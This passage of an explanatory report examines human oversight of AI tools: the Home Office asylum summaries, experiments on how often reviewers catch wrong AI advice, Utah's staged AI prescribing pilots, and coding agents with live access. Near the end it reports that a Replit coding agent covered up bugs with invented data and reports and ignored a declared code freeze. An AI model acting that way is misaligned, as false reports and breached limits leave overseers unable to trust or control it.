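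The Home Office replies that people still decide asylum claims. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, the responsible minister, Norris, called the summary tool an aid to casework and said caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (*Asylum*, 2026). If they do, the caseworker in the example will reach page 38 and may realise that the police visit matters. In another answer that month, Norris said that AI doesn't make asylum decisions but provides information that "further informs outcomes". The department therefore doesn't deny that the tools can influence the result.

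The duty to read everything is harder to reconcile with the time saved. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, and argues that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is slightly too strong, because a caseworker who already knows the outline of a case may read the transcript faster, and some in the pilot used the summary as a refresher. But the summaries didn't include page references, so caseworkers couldn't use them to locate the important passages. If a caseworker normally takes 72 minutes to read 50 pages, they would read only 34 pages in 49 minutes at the same speed. The evaluation doesn't report how much of each transcript people read, so it can't show whether they read faster or read less.

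Caseworkers also have reasons to hurry. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of decision-makers said senior managers put quantity before quality, and the department raised its productivity targets in July 2025. According to Norris, the department's quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered all the documents submitted. But a checker can't always tell from a finished decision how carefully the caseworker read the transcript.

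The search tool is somewhat easier to check. The Home Office says caseworkers need to open the full country note, and in the pilot they reported getting enough information and references for 82% of their queries. But a caseworker who follows a reference to one note may not discover that another was more relevant.

Claimants are the people most likely to notice when a summary of their interview leaves something out. They can correct the interview record, but Illingworth notes that they can't see the summary, and Norris confirmed that the department gives them no details of the tools it uses. In the legal opinion, lawyers working for a campaign group argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the AI and show them its output. Their opinion is not a court ruling, but showing claimants the summary would also help catch omissions, although the department would have to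 translate it and wait for a reply.

### The tools in everyday use

The Home Office made the search tool available to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that Foxglove, another campaign group, had called for the rollout to be paused. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, but now they check only a sample.

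Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% of them, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They then reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. Both rates are higher than the 9% in the pilot, but the comparison is rough because the criteria have changed.

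The new criteria are especially weak on omissions. Illingworth quotes the department's explanation that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low consistency score. The specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. The summary that left out the police visit could therefore pass.

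Open Rights Group criticises the department for checking only about 0.3% of summaries, based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months. Like the insurer's weekly sample of payments, these checks can estimate the error rate but correct very few individual mistakes. With 203 randomly chosen summaries, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. If all 70,000 cases had a summary and 15% were faulty, caseworkers would have received about 10,500 faulty summaries. Nobody has published how many they caught, but if they caught half, about 5,250 would have got through.

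Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. They may well have noticed many more faults without reporting them, so this number is a poor measure of how often they catch faults. Norris had said in April that specialist testing of the search tool was continuing, but a new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that it had stopped.

It is also unclear whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculates that average monthly decisions since April 2026 have been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. The tools may not have caused this slowdown, because staffing and the number of waiting claims also affect these figures. Still, the figures show that minutes saved in a pilot don't automatically lead to more decisions.

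The tools were still in use in late October 2026, and Open Rights Group was calling on the Home Office to suspend them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspectorate had asked the group for more information while choosing its topics for the following year. The Home Office said it monitors the tools regularly and had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

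### Two routes from information to a decision

Informational tools can affect people in two ways, and an organisation needs different checks for each. Someone may act on the output directly, as Moffatt did by booking a flight, or the output may replace a source that a decision-maker would otherwise have read.

If customers act directly on a chatbot's answers, the company has to catch errors before customers see them or compensate customers afterwards. Air Canada could have made its chatbot show the official bereavement policy word for word. It could also have honoured the chatbot's promise, which would have cost less than C$700 and given the airline a reason to fix the mistake quickly. Complaints can help a company find errors like this one, but a passenger who is wrongly told that no discount exists may pay the full fare and never complain.

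Complaints are even less useful when a summary replaces its source, because the person affected often doesn't know the summary exists. The organisation has to compare a sample of summaries with the originals, count important omissions as failures, and find out whether staff still read the originals.

One tool can affect decisions by both routes, as the hypothetical insurer's assistant would if it drafted letters for customers and summarised claim files for adjusters. Before launch, the insurer should list who could act on each output without anyone else checking it, and which documents staff might stop reading once they have a summary. If a misleading letter could persuade a customer to drop a valid claim, or if adjusters are likely to decide from the summary alone, the insurer should check those outputs as carefully as it checks recommendations.

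## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong AI advice

Organisations usually worry less about a tool that recommends than about one that acts, because they expect a person to correct bad recommendations. Researchers can test that expectation by deliberately showing people wrong AI advice and counting how often they still reach the right answer. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with text from language models. In most of these experiments, reviewers failed to correct more than half of the wrong advice.

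### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional sources. The researchers randomly chose half of the doctors and inserted errors into the recommendations for three of their six cases. The other half received recommendations without errors.

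Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors with flawed recommendations also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5% in the other group.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because half of the advice was sound. If the doctors did as well as the comparison group on the three cases with sound advice, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with a planted error. That isn't quite the rate at which they caught errors, because some may not have looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

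The trial had no group without AI, which makes the 14-point difference harder to interpret. Some doctors may have shown automation bias by abandoning a correct diagnosis after seeing wrong advice. Others may have done worse without automation bias, because they could not solve the case alone and did not receive the correct advice that helped the comparison group.

### Right advice, wrong advice and none

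*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) does separate these effects, in an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help clients apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

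Overall, caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly on their own and 70% with suggestions from a chatbot. Those with the most accurate chatbots answered 76% correctly.

On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without a suggestion. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to 18.5%, slightly worse than random guessing among four or five options. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to 30%, so many caseworkers must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

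The 18.5% can serve as a catch rate in the formula for uncaught errors. The real chatbot that inspired the experiment answered 85% of the study's questions correctly, an error rate of 15%. For 1,000 questions:

uncaught errors = 1,000 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.185) ≈ 122

Caseworkers would correct only 28 of the chatbot's 150 mistakes. The true number of uncaught errors would probably be higher, because the 35 questions used to measure the catch rate were harder than average and the chatbot would presumably get more of them wrong.

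The formula leaves out mistakes that caseworkers made after seeing a correct suggestion, which were more common in this experiment. They answered 27% of those questions wrongly, which would add about 230 mistakes. In total, they would give about 620 wrong answers without the chatbot, 350 with it, and 150 if they always followed its suggestions, so reviewing the suggestions led to more mistakes than accepting them all.

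Gosciak and colleagues regard the unused correct suggestions as the bigger problem. That is true if every mistake is equally harmful, but it may not be if the chatbot's errors would lead clients to lose benefits while the caseworkers' own errors mostly cause delays. The caseworkers also had little idea when to trust the chatbot. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and its actual accuracy was 0.04, which is almost zero.

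### Better than people, worse than the best of the two

The same pattern appears across many other tasks. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), a medium-sized improvement. But where researchers also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). An earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern in 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

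The comparison with AI alone is less certain because it rests on only 171 of the results. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the newer analysis, and the authors checked only small samples of that work themselves. The pooled results mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, so they don't show how often reviewers catch wrong advice.

A reviewer may be worth the cost even if they don't improve average performance, for example if they reject a lot of good advice but stop one disastrous payment. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that adding a person to an accurate system will make it more accurate.

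### Doctors who answered before seeing the advice

Reviewers might do better if they commit to an answer first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors from 21 countries who work in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

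The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer 31 times out of 48 (65%).

That 65% overstates the catch rate because it excludes questions that both the doctor and the AI got wrong. The published counts imply 44 such cases, and the doctors corrected none of them. So the doctors' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. Before seeing the AI's answer, they had been right in 52% of those 92 cases.

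When doctors thought that at least one source passage supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. These results are a problem for the common advice to make AI systems cite their sources, and for the FDA's assumption that doctors can review a recommendation if they can see its basis.

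The numbers are small, though, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad passages at random. Doctors rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to change their minds may have given higher ratings.

### Programmers and defects that pass the tests

Programmers can run the AI's work as well as read it, which should make errors easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%).

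The table compares the four experiments.

| Reviewers | Right without AI advice | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits caseworkers (Gosciak and colleagues) | 38% | 18.5% |
| Dermatology doctors (Chanda and colleagues) | 52% | 34% |
| Programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Not measured | 39% |
| AI-trained doctors in Pakistan | Not measured | About 62% (estimate) |

The rates in the table depend heavily on how hard the errors are to spot, so the table is not a ranking of the professions. Among the coding tasks alone, the share of defects that programmers fixed ranged from 8% to 75%.

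### Bias that no single decision reveals

In hiring, AI advice can do harm even if no single recommendation is clearly wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Two of the qualified candidates were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The researchers discarded trials in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, so in every remaining trial participants had picked two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

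Each participant did this once without AI and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, participants without AI favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. With moderately biased advice, participants' choices closely matched the AI's rates. Even participants who considered the advice poor were about 45% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates.

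This experiment can't provide a catch rate because the candidates were equally good, so neither choice was wrong. Using the AI to break ties does harm only when the same preference affects hundreds of shortlists, and a recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time can't see that pattern. An employer would have to compare selection rates across many decisions. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and professional recruiters might behave differently, but they couldn't see the pattern in a single shortlist either.

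### What changes the catch rate

Knowing the subject seems to help more than knowing AI. Programmers who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediates and 17% for beginners, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Caseworkers' years in the job were also only weakly related to their accuracy.

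The evidence that reviewers catch more errors when they have more time is weak. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time probably went on repairing the defect. The gap therefore doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology with a different kind of AI, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. The bias wasn't more frequent under time pressure, but there were too few cases to rule out a moderate effect. Time pressure may also have made the resulting errors worse. Reviewers still need enough time to read the material, and a caseworker can't read a 50-page transcript in a minute.

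Rare errors may be harder to catch because reviewers stop expecting them. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since that failure. The 11 attempts came from just six people, so this is weak evidence at most. The caseworkers followed suggestions about equally often whether the chatbot was mostly right or often wrong, but they answered only 45 questions, which isn't much like using a tool that rarely fails over several months.

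An accurate system can also be fairly safe even when its reviewers aren't especially vigilant, because rare errors limit the total harm. In the trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI, which wasn't a language model, was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

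Asking people to judge first doesn't solve the problem. The dermatology doctors all did so and still caught only a third of the AI's errors, though the study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether judging first helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Recording the first answer also lets the organisation count how often AI advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. But reviewers who judge first do the whole task themselves, so the AI saves them little time.

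Explanations seem to make AI advice more persuasive, which helps when the advice is right. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone when the AI's advice came with explanations, but this is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways. Explanations may not help when the advice is wrong. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. The dermatology results fit both findings, since acceptance of both good and bad answers was higher when the sources looked supportive.

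Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught an error. Programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed the defect. Having reviewers sign a form to certify that they were satisfied with the AI's work would therefore have caught very few of these defects.

### Giving reviewers independent information

The most promising measure so far gives reviewers a warning from outside the system they are checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each case. The rating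 was an average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The true benefit could thus be quite small, and because the doctors received both cues together, the trial can't show which one worked. The ratings may also help less in practice than in the trial. Other models may easily notice an error that a researcher inserted but miss one that a language model makes naturally, because they might make the same mistake. A hospital could test this by collecting real errors from its own system and checking how many turn the light red.

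Feedback may help too. Programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions turned out. Everyone received the feedback, though, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

Organisations can also give people and AI separate parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results with this division, though this too is only a correlation. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers might not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. Warnings about the chatbot's limits are easier to add, but the same researchers caution that a warning can also make people distrust correct advice.

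### From the laboratory to the office

Some features of these experiments probably made reviewers miss more errors than they would in practice. The researchers asked the caseworkers and the dermatology doctors not to look anything up, and caseworkers typically spent 37 seconds on a question. No client or patient would suffer if they were wrong. Gosciak and colleagues also chose the most plausible wrong suggestion available for each question, and real errors may be more obvious.

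Other features of these experiments make reviewers look better at catching errors. Participants knew researchers were studying them, had no backlog, and could overrule the AI without explaining themselves to a manager. In the Pakistani trial, a doctor who noticed one serious error had good reason to suspect the rest of the advice.

Newer models should make fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. The caseworkers overcame 30% of wrong suggestions on easy questions but only 13% on hard ones, and a better model will presumably fail mostly on hard ones. If the error rate dropped from 15% to 3% and the catch rate from 18.5% to 13%, uncaught errors per 1,000 questions would still fall from 122 to 26, but reviewers would catch only about 4 errors instead of 28.

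In daily work, underuse may be a bigger problem than over-reliance. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a chatbot for benefits caseworkers that included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, reports that use of the chatbot tended to decline. Staff who stop asking for its advice avoid being misled but also lose any benefit from it.

### Green's case against oversight policies

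Low catch rates can do political as well as practical damage. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Requiring human oversight then makes a flawed system seem safe and acceptable, and it lets the agency and the vendor blame whoever signed the decision. A caseworker who misses four out of five of a chatbot's errors could be held responsible for all of them, even though the experiment suggests that most colleagues would have done the same.

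Green would instead have agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Green adds that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. The researchers who ran the hiring experiment argue in a Brookings article that rules calling for a human in the loop don't address AI's influence on people's judgement.

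Wilson and colleagues still consider people essential to high-stakes decisions because people are flexible, accountable and capable of moral judgement. Defenders of oversight can also argue that the experiments mostly tested it under bad conditions. Reviewers need enough time, the authority to overrule the system, and information that doesn't come from it. The trial with traffic lights supports the need for independent information, and the dermatology doctors resisted wrong answers very well when they judged that the sources didn't support those answers. The experiments provide little evidence about authority, since every participant was free to ignore the AI.

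Green has the stronger argument about who should provide the evidence. An agency that relies on reviewers to make a system safe should have to show that they catch its errors, because the measured rates are too low to assume they do. But weak oversight isn't always a reason to reject the system. By the estimate above, the caseworkers would give 350 wrong answers with a poorly supervised chatbot and 620 without one, so a ban would leave more clients with bad advice.

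An agency can get this evidence fairly cheaply before launch by running a practice exercise, as the Home Office could have done with its rejected asylum summaries. If staff caught 40 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between 30% and 50%. That estimate is precise enough for an agency that had counted on 90% to see that it should change its plans.

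## AI prescribing in Utah: oversight that loosens in stages

In Utah, a doctor initially approves every prescription that an AI system recommends. If the doctors agree with the system often enough, the state lets the company drop that approval and have doctors check prescriptions afterwards. The same software can move from recommending to acting without any change to its code. Reviewers in experiments missed many wrong recommendations, so the doctors' agreement may not show that the system's recommendations are right.

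Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can suspend specific state rules for one company for up to a year at a time, if the agency that enforces those rules also agrees in writing. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which regulates doctors and pharmacists.

### Renewals for chronic conditions

The first prescribing agreement went to Doctronic, a New York startup that runs a health chatbot. The parties signed it in October 2025, and Utah announced the pilot in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a renewal works. The patient proves their identity online and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the prescription with pharmacy records and asks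 about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor.

The pilot covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the list included some drugs for which the same memo proposes requiring laboratory tests: current results before the software renews certain blood thinners, and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone.

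Under the original agreement, a doctor would approve each renewal for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000, a doctor would review each renewal after the software had sent it to the pharmacy. After that, doctors would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first step, so that each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before moving to the second. Under the original rule, 250 uneventful renewals of common drugs could have allowed the software to renew blood thinners without a doctor's prior approval.

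Doctronic was still in the first stage about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Results from the first five months came from Doctronic's own doctors, and the published percentages came without a number of cases. For every 1,000 requests, they imply roughly the following:

- The software recommended renewal in 720 cases and referred the other 280 to a doctor.
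- The first doctor agreed with 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 65.
- A second doctor examined those 65 and approved most of them, leaving about 22 that neither doctor approved.
- Doctors considered 87 of the 280 referrals overly cautious.

The agreement rate is therefore 91% or 97%, depending on whether the second opinion counts. The second doctor seems to have examined only cases where the first had disagreed with the software, so the second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. The doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate, so a fact the patient never mentioned wouldn't necessarily show up as a disagreement.

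About three months after launch, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also says that Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

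### New prescriptions for acne

On October 5, 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription for it. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

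The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives stricter conditions for the first stage. Two doctors must independently approve each prescription. To advance, the company must show at least 95% agreement between doctors and the AI "across hundreds of cases", and the AI must not have missed any hard stops, which are rules that block a prescription or send the patient to a doctor. Reaching the hundredth patient therefore looks more like a minimum requirement than an automatic trigger for the next stage. For the last stage, the state describes a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions instead of a weekly sample.

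Nolla's AI has a larger role than Doctronic's, because starting a treatment when no doctor has already made the diagnosis requires more judgement than continuing one. But the stakes are probably higher with Doctronic's, whose drugs include some that can cause fatal bleeding, while Nolla's can prescribe only creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. IMDRF's medical grid scores role and stakes separately to account for differences like this.

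### How the limits contain an error

A short drug list prevents some errors without anyone having to notice them. Nolla's system can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, even if it misjudges a patient. Its hard stops also exclude patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and those with severe acne. These hard stops depend on accurate information, and a patient who doesn't know she is pregnant will report that she isn't.

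The choice of drugs also determines whether later review can still help. If a doctor finds a week later that an acne cream was unsuitable, the patient can usually stop using it and recover from any irritation. But a week may be too long for someone who should have stopped taking a blood thinner before surgery. Later review can therefore limit the harm from most of Nolla's errors, but it may come too late for some of Doctronic's.

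Automatic escalation to a doctor works only when the software detects that a case is difficult, although patients can always ask for a doctor and pharmacists can question a renewal. The state says companies in the two pilots must gain nothing by escalating fewer cases. Yet Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could spare patients unnecessary delays, but the first-stage results would then come from a more cautious version of the software than the one in use.

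Liability gives the companies a reason to prevent errors, but that incentive was initially weak. Doctronic's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state objected in its May memo, pointing out that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement. Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers from the start. Companies must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves.

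Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, but under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division won't discipline that doctor for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. The state's published answers still describe the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched". Injured patients can still sue, but it is unclear whether the company would bear the same responsibility as a doctor. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts "have not worked that out" (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

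### What a clean record proves

Suppose Nolla's first 100 prescriptions contain no errors at all. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^100. Even with an error rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%, so a clean run can't rule out a rate of 3% at the usual 95% confidence. The general version is called the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean cases

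| Clean cases | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages, as first agreed) | 0.24% | 24 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates could be far lower. But Nolla could meet Utah's 95% agreement standard even with five disagreements in 100 cases, and the long-run disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10%. Some disagreements would only reflect differences of opinion between doctors.

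The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every error. Otherwise, the limit has to be divided by the share of errors they catch. In one experiment, dermatology doctors caught 34%. At that rate, 100 cases with no detected errors are compatible with an error rate as high as about 9%, and 500 with one as high as about 1.8%. Nolla's second reviewer should help. If each doctor caught 34% of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 56%, and the limit after 100 cases would fall to about 5%. But their misses probably are related, because both doctors may be working from a history that the same software collected.

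Utah could measure the catch rate by planting errors in the doctors' queue during the first stage, when nothing reaches a pharmacy without their approval. By the rule of three, if the doctors caught 30 out of 30 planted errors, they might still be missing up to about 10% of errors of that kind.

Rare harms are a separate problem. If one patient in 2,000 has a serious reaction that the AI should have foreseen, there is a 78% chance that none of the first 500 patients will have one. Among 20,000 patients, about ten would have such a reaction. To show with 95% confidence that the harm affects fewer than one patient in 10,000, Nolla would need about 30,000 cases without one, and someone would have to follow those patients long enough for the harm to appear.

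How well a review can rule out a particular error depends on how many cases could have revealed it. If only ten of Nolla's first 100 patients have a reason for exclusion and the AI stops all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of such patients in the long run. Doctronic's drug list has more than 30 drugs in its cardiovascular class. If the state counts that class as one group, the 250 prescriptions may include only a handful for some of those drugs.

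The cases may not be independent either. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Ten patients with three prescriptions each provide less evidence than 30 different patients, because one misunderstanding about a patient's health can affect all three prescriptions. Early users may also be healthier, or better at describing their symptoms, than later ones.

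### The doctors' objections

In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that, because a doctor was approving every renewal, the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". That is a reasonable answer about the first stage, provided the doctors check properly, but it doesn't answer an objection to the later stages.

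The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, made that objection more precisely in June. It argued that agreement between doctors and the AI doesn't by itself show that the system is safe to use without a doctor's review, and warned that reviewers may trust the software too much. It opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence, including evidence on whether the AI misses clinically significant problems.

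The state's better argument is that ordinary renewals aren't reviewed very carefully either. In its May memo, the state notes that doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency 30-day refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The state also acknowledges in the memo that this comparison isn't a complete defence. A local pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and missing medical records matter most in long-term illness.

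The state still decided not to recommend that Doctronic obtain full health records before every renewal. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and requiring full records could shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The state instead proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason when they decline.

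The two sides also disagree about how much harm waiting would do. Doctronic argues that a shortage of primary care doctors already delays renewals, according to eMarketer's *Utah state medical board sounds alarm on AI prescription pilot*. The state's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, since people also stop taking medicines because of cost or side effects. About three months into the pilot, the state said it didn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

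In response to the criticism, the state removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, from Doctronic's list. It also set up a working group with the medical board, began an independent review of Doctronic's results, and said outside evaluators would vet new proposals.

A longer review period would do less to settle Mello's concern about "scope creep", reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She argues that once an organisation has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Doctronic's current list has no injections, so even a perfect record with those drugs would provide little evidence of whether the AI can renew injections safely.

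## Coding agents with permission to change live systems

In Utah, a company needs the state's agreement before its software can act without a doctor's prior approval, but a programmer can give a coding tool similar freedom in seconds by changing a setting or supplying a password.

Suppose the insurer uses a language model to maintain its claims software. At first, a programmer pastes code into a chat window, the model drafts a correction, and the programmer copies it back. This is an informational use. Then the programmer lets the model change the project's files and run commands to test its own work. If the programmer's computer also stores the password to the live claims database, the model can now delete customers' records. The insurer still describes the model as a tool for drafting code, but the use has moved from the lowest tier to the highest without anyone buying or approving a new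 system.

Many programmers now use agents of this kind. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which the share of developers using AI agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit to build an app for SaaStr, the online community he founded for software entrepreneurs. Replit users describe the software they want in ordinary language, which they call "vibe coding", and its agent writes the code, tests it and helps to publish the result. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reconstructs the order of events from Lemkin's posts.

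The project began well, and on July 17 Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. A day later he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and reports. He had also declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing without his permission. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions in the project contained the same rule and told the agent to show him every proposed change first. SaaStr puts the number of warnings at eleven, all in capital letters. (The Register quotes the same number just after describing a set of fictional people that the agent had created, so it isn't clear that all eleven concerned the freeze.)

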